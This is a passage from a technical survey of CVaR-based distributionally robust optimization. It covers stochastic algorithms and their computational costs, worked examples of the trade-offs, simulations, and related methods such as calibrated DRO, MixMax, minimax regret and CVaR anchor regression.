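The difference measures how much the estimate changes when the batch size doubles. In the ten-loss example, the estimates for batches of one, two and four are 1.20, 1.92 and 2.04, so the corrections average 0.72 for the first doubling and 0.12 for the second. Dividing each correction by its probability makes up for how rarely it occurs. In expectation, the small batch plus all the corrections gives the same gradient as a batch of the largest size.

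With m₀ = 10 and a limit of ten doublings, the expected gradient is the same as for a batch of 10,240 examples, but the average step uses only 110. The drawback is higher variance, because rare corrections are multiplied by a large factor.

### Gradient descent on the model and the threshold

With the dual formula from the previous section, SGD can adjust θ and the threshold η together. Meng and Gower (2023), in *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond*, write out the update for a single random example:

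- If its loss is at or below η, leave θ alone and lower η by γ.
- If its loss is above η, move θ against the gradient with a step size of γ/α, and raise η by γ(1 − α)/α.

At α = 0.05, an example whose loss is above the threshold η raises η by 19γ, and any other example lowers it by γ. These changes balance when one example in 20 has a loss above η, which is the correct threshold for the worst 5% of examples.

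The dual objective is an ordinary average over examples, so its gradient estimates are unbiased. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, use this to prove a bound for convex losses with bounded gradients. If the algorithm goes through n examples once and averages the parameters from all its steps, the model's expected CVaR on the underlying distribution exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times 1/(α√n).

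*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2020) explains that the algorithm's gradient estimates have high variance. (This is Kfir Levy, not Daniel Levy, the first author of the bias bound.) Once η is about right, only a share α of the examples in a random batch affects the model on average, and the algorithm multiplies their gradients by 1/α. At α = 0.05, a batch of 20 contains no such example about 36% of the time, and when it does contain one, the algorithm multiplies that example's gradient by 20. Mini-batch CVaR avoids both problems because the weights in a batch always add up to 1.

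### Softer thresholds and model-based steps

Some of the difficulty comes from the sharp corner in (ℓ − η)₊. As a loss crosses the threshold, its weight jumps from zero to the maximum. Soma and Yoshida replace the corner with a smooth curve, for instance

$$\rho_\varepsilon(u) = \varepsilon \log\big(1 + e^{u/\varepsilon}\big)$$

where u = ℓ − η and a larger ε gives a rounder curve. The weight of an example now rises gradually. With η = 2 and ε = 0.5, losses of 3, 2 and 1 have 88%, 50% and 12% of the maximum weight. The change raises the objective by at most ε/α, so ε has to be small when α is.

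Soma and Yoshida introduced the smoothing so that their proof would cover several passes over the same data, which practical training almost always needs. For convex, smooth losses, the guarantee worsens only by a constant factor. Their result for smooth nonconvex losses is much weaker. It bounds how far the joint objective can lie above the model's own CVaR, a gap that shrinks only like n^(−1/6), but doesn't show that the model is close to the best one.

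Meng and Gower keep the corner and change the step instead. An ordinary gradient step treats the whole objective as a straight line near the current parameters. That line can go below zero, which (ℓ − η)₊ never does, and steps based on it can overshoot. Their method draws the straight line only for the loss ℓ and leaves the corner in place. The resulting update still has a closed form. With separate step sizes γ_θ and γ_η, it is

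$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma_\theta\, s\, \nabla\ell, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta - \gamma_\eta + \gamma_\eta\, s, \qquad s = \min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha},\; \frac{(\ell - \eta + \gamma_\eta)_+}{\gamma_\theta \|\nabla \ell\|^2 + \gamma_\eta}\right\}$$

When an example's loss is far below the threshold, s = 0 and the example does not change the model. When its loss is far above the threshold, s = 1/α, as in the ordinary method. In between, s is just large enough to make the predicted loss equal the new threshold.

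η and θ have separate step sizes because η is measured in units of loss and θ is not. If a developer switches from measuring losses in dollars to cents, every loss becomes 100 times larger, and no single step size suits both parameters before and after the switch. Meng and Gower therefore multiply γ_η by the initial average loss and divide γ_θ by it.

They tested the method at α = 0.05 on linear models, with step sizes spanning ten orders of magnitude. On synthetic data, it tolerated a much wider range of step sizes than the ordinary method for squared and logistic losses, but there was barely any difference for absolute losses. On four real data sets, the methods gave similar results after careful tuning, so the benefit is mostly reduced tuning effort. The proven convergence rate is also still one over the square root of the number of steps, though with better constants, and again holds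 only for convex losses.

### Adaptive sampling

Curi and colleagues tackle the variance at its source. Uniform batches rarely contain tail examples, so their algorithm learns to draw those examples more often. They set it up as a game in which a *learner* picks θ to lower the loss and a *sampler* picks the distribution q over examples to raise it. The sampler keeps a score wᵢ for each of the n training examples, all equal to 1 at the start. Each round then has four parts:

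1. The scores determine the sampling distribution q.
2. The sampler draws an example i from q.
3. The learner takes an ordinary SGD step on that example, with no extra multiplier.
4. The sampler multiplies wᵢ by the exponential of ℓᵢ/qᵢ times a small step size.

Dividing by qᵢ in the last part compensates for how seldom the sampler draws some examples. Without it, an example could get a high score just by being drawn often.

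The distribution q must also stay inside the candidate set. To ensure this, Curi and colleagues turn the scores into a distribution over sets of k = αn examples, in which the probability of a set is proportional to the product of its members' scores. This distribution is a simple case of a *determinantal point process*. They define qᵢ as the probability that a set drawn from it contains example i, divided by k. That probability is at most 1, so qᵢ is at most 1/k, which is the CVaR limit.

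After T rounds, the expected training CVaR exceeds its minimum by an amount of order √(n log n / T), plus the learner's error. The bound is therefore not very informative until T is well above n. It also assumes that the learner can solve weighted ERM problems almost perfectly, which SGD can do when the loss is convex. The problem is NP-hard in general for neural networks, so Curi and colleagues instead cite SGD's success in practice.

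In the neural-network experiments, adaptive sampling matched ERM's accuracy on three image data sets and had a lower CVaR. In one comparison, adaptive sampling reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes through the data, compared with 9 for ERM and 21 for a smoothed threshold method. Joint gradient descent on θ and η never got above 70%. Adaptive sampling also did best when the class proportions differed between training and test data.

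Joint gradient descent's poor accuracy can't be due only to its variance, which is the explanation Curi and colleagues give. On their logistic regression tasks, it reached a lower CVaR than adaptive sampling while predicting nearly equal probabilities for both classes. Such a classifier has a loss of about 0.69 on every example, so its CVaR is also about 0.69 at any α. This can be lower than the CVaR of a more accurate classifier that makes a few confident mistakes. Meng and Gower used a full-batch solver, which has no sampling noise, to compute the minimum-CVaR classifier for the Covertype data set, and its average accuracy was also poor. So part of adaptive sampling's advantage in accuracy may come from not fully minimising CVaR. However, Soma and Yoshida report classification tasks on which their CVaR algorithms were more accurate than standard ones.

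Sampling is easier over a few classes than over thousands of examples. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) applies the game to classes, for networks that train on images with small perturbations chosen to cause errors. Half of the sampling probability is always spread evenly across the classes, so every class keeps being sampled. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on perturbed images from the worst class rose from 23.5% to 32.0%, while average accuracy fell from 51.4% to 50.1%. A sampler over individual examples reached only 23.7% on the worst class. The class-based method is closer to group DRO than to CVaR-DRO, and it depends on the class labels matching the failures that matter.

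### How much computation each method needs

Levy and colleagues compare algorithms by the number of gradient evaluations they need before the model's expected CVaR is within ε of the minimum. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantees for convex losses with bounded gradients are:

| Method | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
| ERM with SGD, for comparison | 1/ε² |
| Exact search at every step | n/ε² |
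| Adaptive sampling | n/ε² |
| Joint gradient descent on θ and η | 1/(α²ε²) |
| Mini-batch CVaR | 1/(αε²) to 1/(αε⁴) |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | 1/(αε²) |

Mini-batch CVaR achieves the better of its two rates if the loss function is smooth and the losses have no large gap near the threshold. The proof also uses a slightly softened CVaR and an accelerated form of gradient descent.

At α = 0.01, the multilevel method needs about 100 times as many evaluations as ERM, and joint gradient descent needs about 10,000 times as many. Neither multiple depends on the size of the training set. Levy and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm that learns from randomly drawn examples, some convex problem requires at least on the order of 1/(αε²) examples, even when the model has only one parameter. In their construction, only about a fraction α of the examples drawn are informative.

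None of these rates applies to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The bounds on the bias and variance of mini-batch CVaR still hold, because they concern the estimate for a given model. A large enough batch therefore gives nearly the right objective, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find its minimum.

### Levy and colleagues' experiments

Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks, so the problems were convex. One task mixed the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set with 600 typed digits, at α = 0.02. The other was ImageNet, at α = 0.1. They counted how many passes through the data each method needed to come within 2% of the best training objective:

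| Task | Best mini-batch | Exact search at every step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CVaR | 115 | 1,035 | 9 times |
| ImageNet, CVaR | 9 | 245 | 27 times |

Across these and two chi-squared objectives, the speed-ups ranged from 9 to 36 times.

The bias did much less harm than the theory allows. On the digits, batches of 50 came within 2% of the optimum, even though each has only one tail example. Levy and colleagues measured the bias and found that small batches gave estimates well below the true CVaR. They tentatively suggest that the bias is nearly the same for every model, so it lowers the whole objective without moving the minimum much. Batches of ten were too small on the digits, and the resulting models behaved more like models trained with ERM.

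The multilevel estimator has a better guarantee, but its variance made it converge more slowly than well-tuned mini-batches. Joint gradient descent kept up with mini-batch CVaR at α = 0.02 but fell further behind as α decreased to 0.0002, which is consistent with the α² in its rate. A game-based method similar to adaptive sampling was faster than mini-batches on the digits but much slower on ImageNet. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the number of misclassified training examples, which was under 100 for the digits and over 100,000 for ImageNet.

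Levy and colleagues also compared the robust models with ERM on test data. On the digits, the loss on the worst subgroup, usually the typed 9s, was 17.5% to 27% lower. Accuracy on that subgroup improved only slightly, and average performance was almost unchanged. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, the loss was 5.6% to 9% lower and accuracy was about four percentage points higher, but the average loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about one point. These results depended on some subgroup labels, because the researchers used a labelled validation set to choose α and the other settings.

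### Work from 2026

Recent theoretical work covers the nonconvex case. *Lower- and upper-C² integrands*, an October 2026 paper on stochastic nonconvex optimisation, treats CVaR as a joint problem in the model and the threshold, and places it in a class of functions with quadratic bounds. *Non-asymptotic analysis of SGLD with discontinuous stochastic gradients* (2026) deals with the jump in the gradient at η. SGLD, or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each SGD step, which helps it leave poor local minima. Research in this area has produced error bounds for nonconvex objectives whose gradients are continuous only on average. The SGLD paper applies its analysis to portfolios, not neural networks.

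*Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) combines two of the remedies above, a softened threshold and non-uniform sampling.

*Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers a network of devices, such as sensors, that must agree on one decision without pooling their data. Each device can measure its loss at a chosen point but cannot access gradients. In every round, it averages its current decision with its neighbours' and moves the result a distance δ in a random direction. It then measures the loss there several times and computes the CVaR of the measurements. If the CVaR is high, the device moves its next decision away from that direction.

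The objective is the average of the devices' separate CVaRs. This average is never higher than the CVaR of the pooled losses at the same α, because weight cannot move from an easy device to a hard one. If one device has all the worst losses, the method protects it less than ordinary CVaR-DRO would.

For convex losses, Wang and colleagues prove that the devices reach agreement even if the connections between them change over time. But with a fixed number s of measurements per round, the bound on the remaining error does not go to zero. One part of the bound grows with δ and the other with 1/(δ√s), so a shorter move increases the effect of measurement noise. With the best choice of δ, halving the bound takes 16 times as many measurements per round.

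## Proofs and simulations on what the trained model favours

CVaR-DRO lowers the loss where the model would otherwise do worst, but raises it on most of the data. In small problems, algebra gives the exact trade-off. Proofs and simulations extend the analysis to mixtures of hidden subpopulations. They also show a weakness of the method, which is that it puts weight on noisy data even if no model could predict that data any better.

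### A shortcut against a steady predictor

Suppose training can produce either of two predictors. The first relies on a shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds, and has a loss of 0.05 on 95% of the data and 4.0 on the remaining 5%. The second has a loss of 0.4 on every example.

ERM picks the shortcut, whose average loss is 0.2475, compared with 0.4. For CVaR, the tail contains the 5% of examples on which the shortcut fails, and easy examples fill the rest. As long as α is at least 0.05, the shortcut's CVaR is

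$$\frac{0.05 \times 4.0 + (\alpha - 0.05) \times 0.05}{\alpha} = 0.05 + \frac{0.1975}{\alpha}$$

The steady predictor's CVaR is 0.4 at every α. CVaR-DRO therefore switches to it once α falls below about 0.56:

| α | CVaR of the shortcut | CVaR of the steady predictor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.2475 | 0.4 | Shortcut |
| 0.6 | 0.379 | 0.4 | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.4 | Steady |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.4 | Steady |
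| 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.4 | Steady |

So α can be larger than the failing subpopulation's share of the data. At α = 0.5, the failures make up only a tenth of the tail, but their losses are high enough to determine which model has the lower CVaR. Milder failures need a smaller α. If the shortcut's loss on the 5% were 1.0 instead of 4.0, the switch would come at about α = 0.14.

The steady predictor cuts the loss on the 5% to a tenth, but its loss on everyone else is eight times as high.

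ERM would also choose the steady predictor if failing examples made up more than about 8.9% of the data, because that predictor would then have the lower average loss. The search over CVaR-DRO's candidate set can raise the share of failing examples from 5% to 5%/α, and CVaR-DRO switches to the steady predictor at the α where it reaches 8.9%.

### Estimating one number

A model with an adjustable parameter can move gradually between the two extremes. For example, suppose the model is a single number θ with squared loss (θ − z)², where z is 0 in 90% of the data and 10 in the other 10%.

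ERM gives the mean, which is 1. As long as θ is below 5, the minority has the higher loss, so the search raises its weight from 0.1 to the limit of 0.1/α. The best θ for the reweighted data is its mean, 10 × 0.1/α = 1/α. Once θ reaches 5, both groups have a loss of 25, and any further move would make the majority the worse-off group. The solution is therefore the smaller of 1/α and 5:

| α | θ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | CVaR | Minority share in the reweighted data |
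|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 10 | 16 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 18 | 24 | 40% |
| 0.2 or less | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

Moving θ from 1 to 2 lowers the minority's loss by 17 and raises the average loss by only 1. Moving it from 4 to 5 lowers the minority's loss by only 11 and raises the average loss by 7.

The last column describes the least favourable mixture, on which ERM would find the same θ as CVaR-DRO. Of the candidate mixtures, it is the one whose best θ has the highest loss. With a minority share of w, the lowest achievable loss is the variance, 100w(1 − w), which peaks at 25 when w is one half. The least favourable mixture is therefore not necessarily the candidate with the most minority data. At α = 0.1, one candidate consists entirely of minority data, but training on it would give θ = 10 and a loss of 100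 for the majority.

The data in this example could equally come from one population with skewed noise, in which one value in ten is 10. CVaR-DRO would give the same answer, because it cannot distinguish a neglected group from noise.

### Mixtures of hidden populations

In the number example, α = 0.2 was enough to reach the even compromise because the minority's values were all identical. Duchi and Namkoong analysed the case where the populations have some random spread and overlap. Each hidden population v makes up a share $p_v$ of the data, and its values are spread around a centre $\theta_v$ with standard normal noise. The task is to estimate a single point θ under squared loss.

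ERM gives the average of the centres, weighted by the shares. As α goes to zero, the CVaR-DRO solution converges to the *minimax estimator*, which minimises the loss of the worst-off population:

$$\theta_{\text{minimax}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{v} \|\theta - \theta_v\|^2$$

This point is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the $\theta_v$. It no longer depends on the populations' shares, and the method finds it without knowing which population each example came from.

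The proof depends on how quickly the tails of a normal distribution shrink. As α falls, the threshold η rises without limit. Once η is high enough, nearly all the examples with losses above it come from the population whose centre is farthest from θ, however rare that population is. Moving θ towards that centre then lowers CVaR, until another population's centre is just as far away.

The limit describes CVaR-DRO on the full underlying distribution. With a finite data set, the tail eventually shrinks to a single example, so the result indicates which way θ moves but is not a reason to set α near zero.

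Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar limit for linear regression, in which each population has its own coefficients $\theta_v$, input covariance $\Sigma_v$ and noise variance $\sigma_v^2$. The solution again converges to the one with the lowest worst-population loss, which is now

$$\max_v \; \Big\{ (\theta - \theta_v)^\top \Sigma_v (\theta - \theta_v) + \sigma_v^2 \Big\}$$

The first term measures how far the model is from the right answer for population v. The second is noise that no choice of θ can reduce, but it still affects which population is worst.

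### Problems where ERM and DRO agree

Sometimes there is nothing to trade. Suppose that one model θ* has the lowest probability of exceeding every loss level t:

$$\Pr[\ell(\theta^*; z) \ge t] \;\le\; \Pr[\ell(\theta; z) \ge t] \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and all } \theta$$

Every quantile and every tail average of the losses of θ* is then as low as possible. Duchi and Namkoong point out that θ* minimises the average loss, CVaR at any α, and the worst case over any chi-squared set.

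They give two examples for linear regression with squared loss. In one, the linear model is correct, and the noise at each input is symmetric around zero with a single peak. In the other, the inputs and the output are jointly normal with mean zero. The noise in the first example can be larger at some inputs than at others. The same line is still correct at every input, so extra weight on the noisy inputs doesn't move it, although the robust method may need more data to estimate the line equally well.

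When the noise is skewed, the two methods can disagree even if the model is correct, as the number example shows. They also disagree when subpopulations conflict so much that no single model can perform well on all of them.

### Duchi and Namkoong's simulations

Duchi and Namkoong ran their simulations with the divergence family that includes chi-squared sets, using powers of 1.5, 2 and 4. None of these is CVaR, so the experiments are evidence about methods closely related to CVaR-DRO. At a given radius ρ, a lower power allows more reweighting.

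The first simulation changed the test distribution. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with five features, after flipping 10% of the labels, and then rotated the true decision boundary by between 0 and 180 degrees. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss and the most robust model had the highest. At large rotations, the order was reversed, probably partly because the robust model made less confident predictions, not better ones. After a 180-degree rotation, nearly every confident prediction is wrong, so a less confident model has a lower loss.

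In the second simulation, one feature had an extra effect on the output, but only in the 5% of examples where that feature was largest. A linear model cannot represent an effect that changes in this way, so as a compromise, the fully robust model applies half of the extra effect to all examples. More robustness lowered the tail losses but slightly raised the average loss.

The third simulation had two hidden groups, one with 90% of the 1,000 training examples and the other with 10%. The robust models fell between ERM and a benchmark that was given the groups and their true coefficients. To choose the amount of robustness without group labels, Duchi and Namkoong sorted the training data by output value into five equal parts, held out a fifth of each part, and picked the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out part. This reduced the minority's loss while raising the average loss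 only slightly.

They then replaced the two groups with a continuous range, from common to increasingly rare types, and tested on an extreme type that never appears in training. They tuned the settings on 100 extra examples from the middle of the range. The model did well on the extreme type and lost little average performance, even though the tuning examples were far from that type.

A partly artificial experiment with images let them vary the size of the minority. They replaced between 0% and 10% of the handwritten digits in a training set with typed ones and trained a linear classifier on features from a neural network. The robust version used a chi-squared set with radius 50. These are the error rates on typed digits:

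| Typed share of training data | ERM, all digits | Robust, all digits | ERM, digit 9 | Robust, digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 0.17% | 11.05% | 9.48% | 19.00% | 10.83% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

Errors on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 points. The benefit was largest for digits on which ERM had high error, though not in every case. With no typed digits in training, the robust model's error on typed 6s was 38.39%, higher than ERM's 35.63%.

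### DRO as average-loss training on another mixture

In the number example, a least favourable mixture existed at every α. In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) asked how far this holds for models with non-convex losses, such as neural networks.

Their first theorem covers DRO over finitely many distributions with differentiable average losses. Any local minimum of the DRO problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training on some mixture of the distributions, meaning that the mixture's average loss has zero gradient there. If no mixture of the gradients were zero, some direction would lower all the average losses at once. A small step that way would lower the largest of them too, so the starting point could not have been a local minimum.

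The theorem applies to CVaR-DRO on n training examples because the candidate distributions are all mixtures of finitely many distributions. So for each CVaR-DRO solution there is a fixed set of example weights, none above 1/(αn), such that gradient descent on the weighted average loss would stay at that solution if started there.

Słowik and Bottou extend the result to infinite sets of distributions. The gradients must be bounded and vary smoothly, and the set must be *tight*, meaning that one bounded region contains nearly all the probability of every distribution in the set. The set of CVaR candidates is always tight, because if the training distribution has a probability of at most αε outside some region, no candidate can have more than ε there.

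#### Stationary points that are not minima

For convex losses, a stationary point is a minimum, so the mixture gives the DRO solution. For other losses it may not. Słowik and Bottou's counterexample has a single parameter w and two distributions with the average losses

$$C_1(w) = \tanh(1 + w) + \varepsilon w^2, \qquad C_2(w) = \tanh(1 - w) + \varepsilon w^2$$

where ε is tiny. The larger of the two losses is lowest at w = 0, where both are about 0.76. The equal mixture of the two does have zero gradient there, but w = 0 is a local *maximum* of its average loss. Training on the mixture would push w away from zero. At w = 3, for instance, the losses are about 1.00 and −0.96. Their average is close to zero, which is much better than 0.76, but the first distribution is worse off than before. No least favourable mixture exists in this case, because every mixture of the two curves bends downwards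 at w = 0.

Słowik and Bottou suspect this rarely matters for large neural networks, since training tends to pass through regions where the loss is flat or bends upwards. They say a firm conclusion would need more evidence.

#### Calibration terms

The converse holds only for an adjusted version of DRO. It subtracts a *calibration term* $r_P$ from each distribution's loss before comparing them:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P \in \mathcal{Q}} \big\{ C_P(\theta) - r_P \big\}$$

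Any local minimum θ* of the average loss on any mixture is also a local solution of the calibrated problem if each $r_P$ equals the loss that θ* has on P. All the adjusted losses at θ* are then zero, so lowering the largest would require lowering every one. That would also lower the average loss on the mixture, which is impossible near a local minimum.

For example, the ERM answer of 1 in the number problem solves a calibrated DRO problem with terms of 1 for the majority and 81 for the minority. Picking those terms means accepting in advance a loss of 81 for the minority. Słowik and Bottou conclude that people using DRO must still answer the hard question of what counts as acceptable when they choose the distributions and calibration terms.

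In a two-class example of plain DRO, one linear classifier has to classify both a majority and a minority group. ERM classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly. DRO over the two groups gets 83% and 82%. The minority gains 24 points and the majority loses 14, so overall accuracy falls unless the minority makes up more than about 37% of the data.

In *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation*, Słowik, Bottou and colleagues (2022) suggest setting a group's calibration term to the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when trained on that group alone. They add that no DRO solution can do better on the group than this. If a speech recogniser trained only on one accent still performs unacceptably on that accent, DRO won't fix it, and developers should look for better data or a better model.

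### Finding the mixture first

If the least favourable mixture exists, one could compute it and then train normally on it. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, do this for group DRO. They avoid the problem of nonconvex losses by optimising over all bounded functions from inputs to predictions instead of over a network's parameters. Cross-entropy (the usual classifier loss) and squared error are convex in the prediction, even when they are not convex in the parameters.

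For finitely many groups and a bounded loss, they prove that the right mixture is the one with the highest *Bayes error*, the lowest loss that any predictor at all could achieve. This is the same property that picked out the 50% mixture in the number example. For squared error, the Bayes error is the average variance of the label given the input. For cross-entropy, it is the average entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label remains once the input is known. Both are concave in the group weights, so gradient steps can find the maximum reliably. The practical method has four steps:

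1. Train a separate model $f_g$ on each group.
2. For the current weights $\lambda_g$, combine these models into the best predictor for the mixture:
$$f_\lambda(x) = \frac{\sum_g \lambda_g\, d_g(x)\, f_g(x)}{\sum_g \lambda_g\, d_g(x)}$$
where $d_g(x)$ is the density of input x in group g.
3. Adjust the weights in the direction that raises the loss of $f_\lambda$ on the mixture, and repeat from the second step.
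4. Train a new model on the final mixture, or keep the combined predictor.

In one of Thudi and Maddison's illustrations, two groups have exactly opposite label probabilities at every input. The method finds the equal mixture of the two groups, for which the best predictor is a random guess. This is the correct group DRO solution, because whenever the model helps one group on an input, it misleads the other.

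The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. The method also needs group labels and, when the groups have different inputs, the input densities, which take a lot of data to estimate if the inputs have many dimensions. The procedure would be infeasible for example-level CVaR-DRO because it would need a separate model for every possible tail.

Thudi and Maddison tested the method with small transformers on sequences from three random processes. Its mixtures gave a lower worst-group loss than equal weights, the average weights from group DRO, or DoReMi, a method for choosing the proportions of language-model training data. The advantage was greatest when the three processes were least alike.

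They also used XGBoost, which builds an ensemble of decision trees, on two tabular datasets. One task was to predict income from US census records, and the other was to use annotations in the CelebA photo collection to predict whether annotators had also marked a celebrity as attractive. Removing features made it harder for one model to predict well for every group. Compared with giving each group equal total weight, MixMax raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 points in three of the twelve settings, and the difference was less than half a point in the other nine. The gains came where separate models for each group did much better than a single balanced model.

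### Noise that attracts weight

A mixture can have a high Bayes error because its groups need conflicting predictions or because its labels are partly random. DRO treats both cases the same way, even though the model learns nothing from extra weight on random labels.

Add noise with variance 30 to the minority in the number example, so that its values scatter around 10. The minority's expected loss is now (10 − θ)² + 30, and the majority's is still θ². At the old solution of 5, these are 55 and 25. The group-level search therefore keeps its weight on the minority, and the solution moves to the point where the two losses are equal:

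$$\theta^2 = (10 - \theta)^2 + 30 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = 6.5$$

Both losses are then 42.25, which requires an α of about 0.15 or less. The majority's loss has risen from 25 to 42.25 because the other group's data is noisy. If the noise variance is at least 100 and α is at most 0.1, the solution is 10 and the majority has no influence on it.

Searching over single examples can make this worse. Suppose the noise takes two values, so that half the minority's numbers are about 15.5 and half are about 4.5. At α = 0.1, example-level CVaR-DRO can put half its weight on the 15.5s, which moves θ to about 7.7. Marginal DRO would stop the search from selecting examples by the noise in their labels, but inputs with noisier labels would still attract weight. Mislabelled examples also attract weight.

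Whether 6.5 is a mistake depends on the purpose. If θ sets a stock level and the loss is money, the minority does lose more, and 6.5 minimises the larger of the two groups' expected losses. But if the aim is to predict each group's typical value, the noise is irrelevant and 5 is the better answer.

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, argue that prediction usually has this second aim. For squared loss, the expected loss of a predictor h on a distribution D splits into two parts:

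$$\mathbb{E}_D[(h(X) - Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}_D[(h(X) - h_0(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}_D[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

where $h_0(X)$ is the true average of Y given X. With only one distribution, the noise term is the same for every h, so minimising the loss also minimises the distance to $h_0$. This is a large part of why squared loss is useful. With several distributions, the noise term differs between them and helps determine which one is the worst.

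### Minimax regret

One reply is to compare each distribution's loss with the best loss possible there. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call the difference *regret* and minimise its worst value:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; z)] - \min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta'; z)] \Big\}$$

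This is DRO with the calibration terms that Słowik and Bottou recommend. In the noisy number example, even the best θ for the minority has a loss of 30, so subtracting 30 from the minority's loss leaves (10 − θ)². The solution over the two groups is then 5 again.

Agarwal and Zhang prove that the two criteria can disagree with a tiny example. One distribution always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model may predict either 0.3 or 0.6, under squared loss:

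| Prediction | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin flip | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO gives 0.6, which does 0.03 better on a coin flip but 0.21 worse on a value that the model could predict well. Minimax regret gives 0.3.

Regret has a failure of its own, which Agarwal and Zhang also describe. Suppose that three models have these losses, where ε is very small:

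| Model | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 |

Minimax regret picks B, whose worst regret is 0.5, just below C's. Compared with C, B gives up 0.5 on distribution 2 to gain ε on distribution 1. This happens because regret on distribution 1 is measured against model A, which is perfect there but useless on distribution 2. DRO picks C, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. They suggest that such cases can arise in practice when the best model for each distribution overfits.

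For the CVaR candidate set, the worst-case regret has a form close to the ordinary objective:

$$\max_{\theta'} \; \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big( \ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta'; z) \big)$$

An example now counts only to the extent that some rival model θ′ would do better on it. This can restrain the search over single examples, but not always. In the version with minority values of about 15.5 and 4.5, minimising example-level regret gives 5 at α = 0.1, while CVaR-DRO gives 7.7. At α = 0.05, the search can put all its weight on the 15.5s. These values are all the same, so there is no noise left to subtract, and minimising regret also gives 7.7.

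Minimax regret and CVaR-DRO differ even without noise. In the original number example at α = 0.5, the minority's share can be anywhere from 0% to 20%, so the best θ ranges from 0 to 2. CVaR-DRO gives 2. Minimax regret gives the midpoint, 1, which is also the ERM answer, because it accounts for the minority's share being lower than in the training data as well as higher.

Regret is also easier to estimate in some cases. For squared loss and a convex set of predictors, Agarwal and Zhang's bound on the error from finite data shrinks as 1/n, while DRO's worst-case loss cannot in general converge faster than about 1/√n. The main drawback is computation. Their algorithm has to find the best model for every distribution in the set, so it suits a modest number of groups. They leave large sets as an open problem.

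Hastings and colleagues reduce that cost for squared loss. They replace the separate models with an adversary that looks for a function f of the inputs that predicts the model's errors:

$$\min_h \max_{D} \max_f \; \mathbb{E}_D\big[\, 2\,(Y - h(X))\, f(X) - f(X)^2 \,\big]$$

The adversary cannot exploit pure noise, because no function of the inputs predicts it. Its best choice is $f = h_0 - h$, which makes the objective equal to the squared distance between the model $h$ and the truth $h_0$. If the adversary is flexible enough, this objective has the same solution as minimax regret. In experiments on synthetic data and CelebA photographs, the method performed about as well as minimax regret and took less time.

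### CVaR anchor regression

Subtracting a fixed reference loss removes the effect of noise only if that effect is the same for every model. This is true of noise in the output but not of noise in the inputs. If a hospital's blood-pressure readings are unreliable, a model that relies on them heavily makes noisier predictions for that hospital than one that ignores them.

In the October 2026 paper on CVaR anchor regression, Londschien separates the two kinds of error before the search begins. For a linear model with coefficients b, the squared loss in an environment e, such as a hospital, splits into

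$$R_e(b) = \mu_e(b)^2 + \sigma_e^2(b)$$

Here $\mu_e$ is the average signed error, which is large if the model systematically predicts too high or too low in that environment. The variance of the errors around that average is $\sigma_e^2$. The method applies CVaR to the systematic part and leaves the variance as an ordinary average, with $w_e$ for the environment's share of the data:

$$\min_b \; \sum_e w_e\, \sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_e(b)^2\big)$$

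The setting γ controls how strongly the method penalises systematic errors. In the noisy number example, the minority's variance of 30 is now a constant that doesn't affect the solution, which is the smaller of 1/α and 5, as it was without noise.

At α = 1, this is ordinary anchor regression, an existing method that penalises the average squared systematic error. It protects against an ellipsoidal set of shifts, which γ can enlarge only in all directions at once. Londschien gives an example in which 90% of the training data has shifts of size 1 in one input and 10% has shifts of size 3 in another. To cover the rare shifts, ordinary anchor regression needs γ of at least 10, which also guards against large shifts in the first input that never happen. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts.

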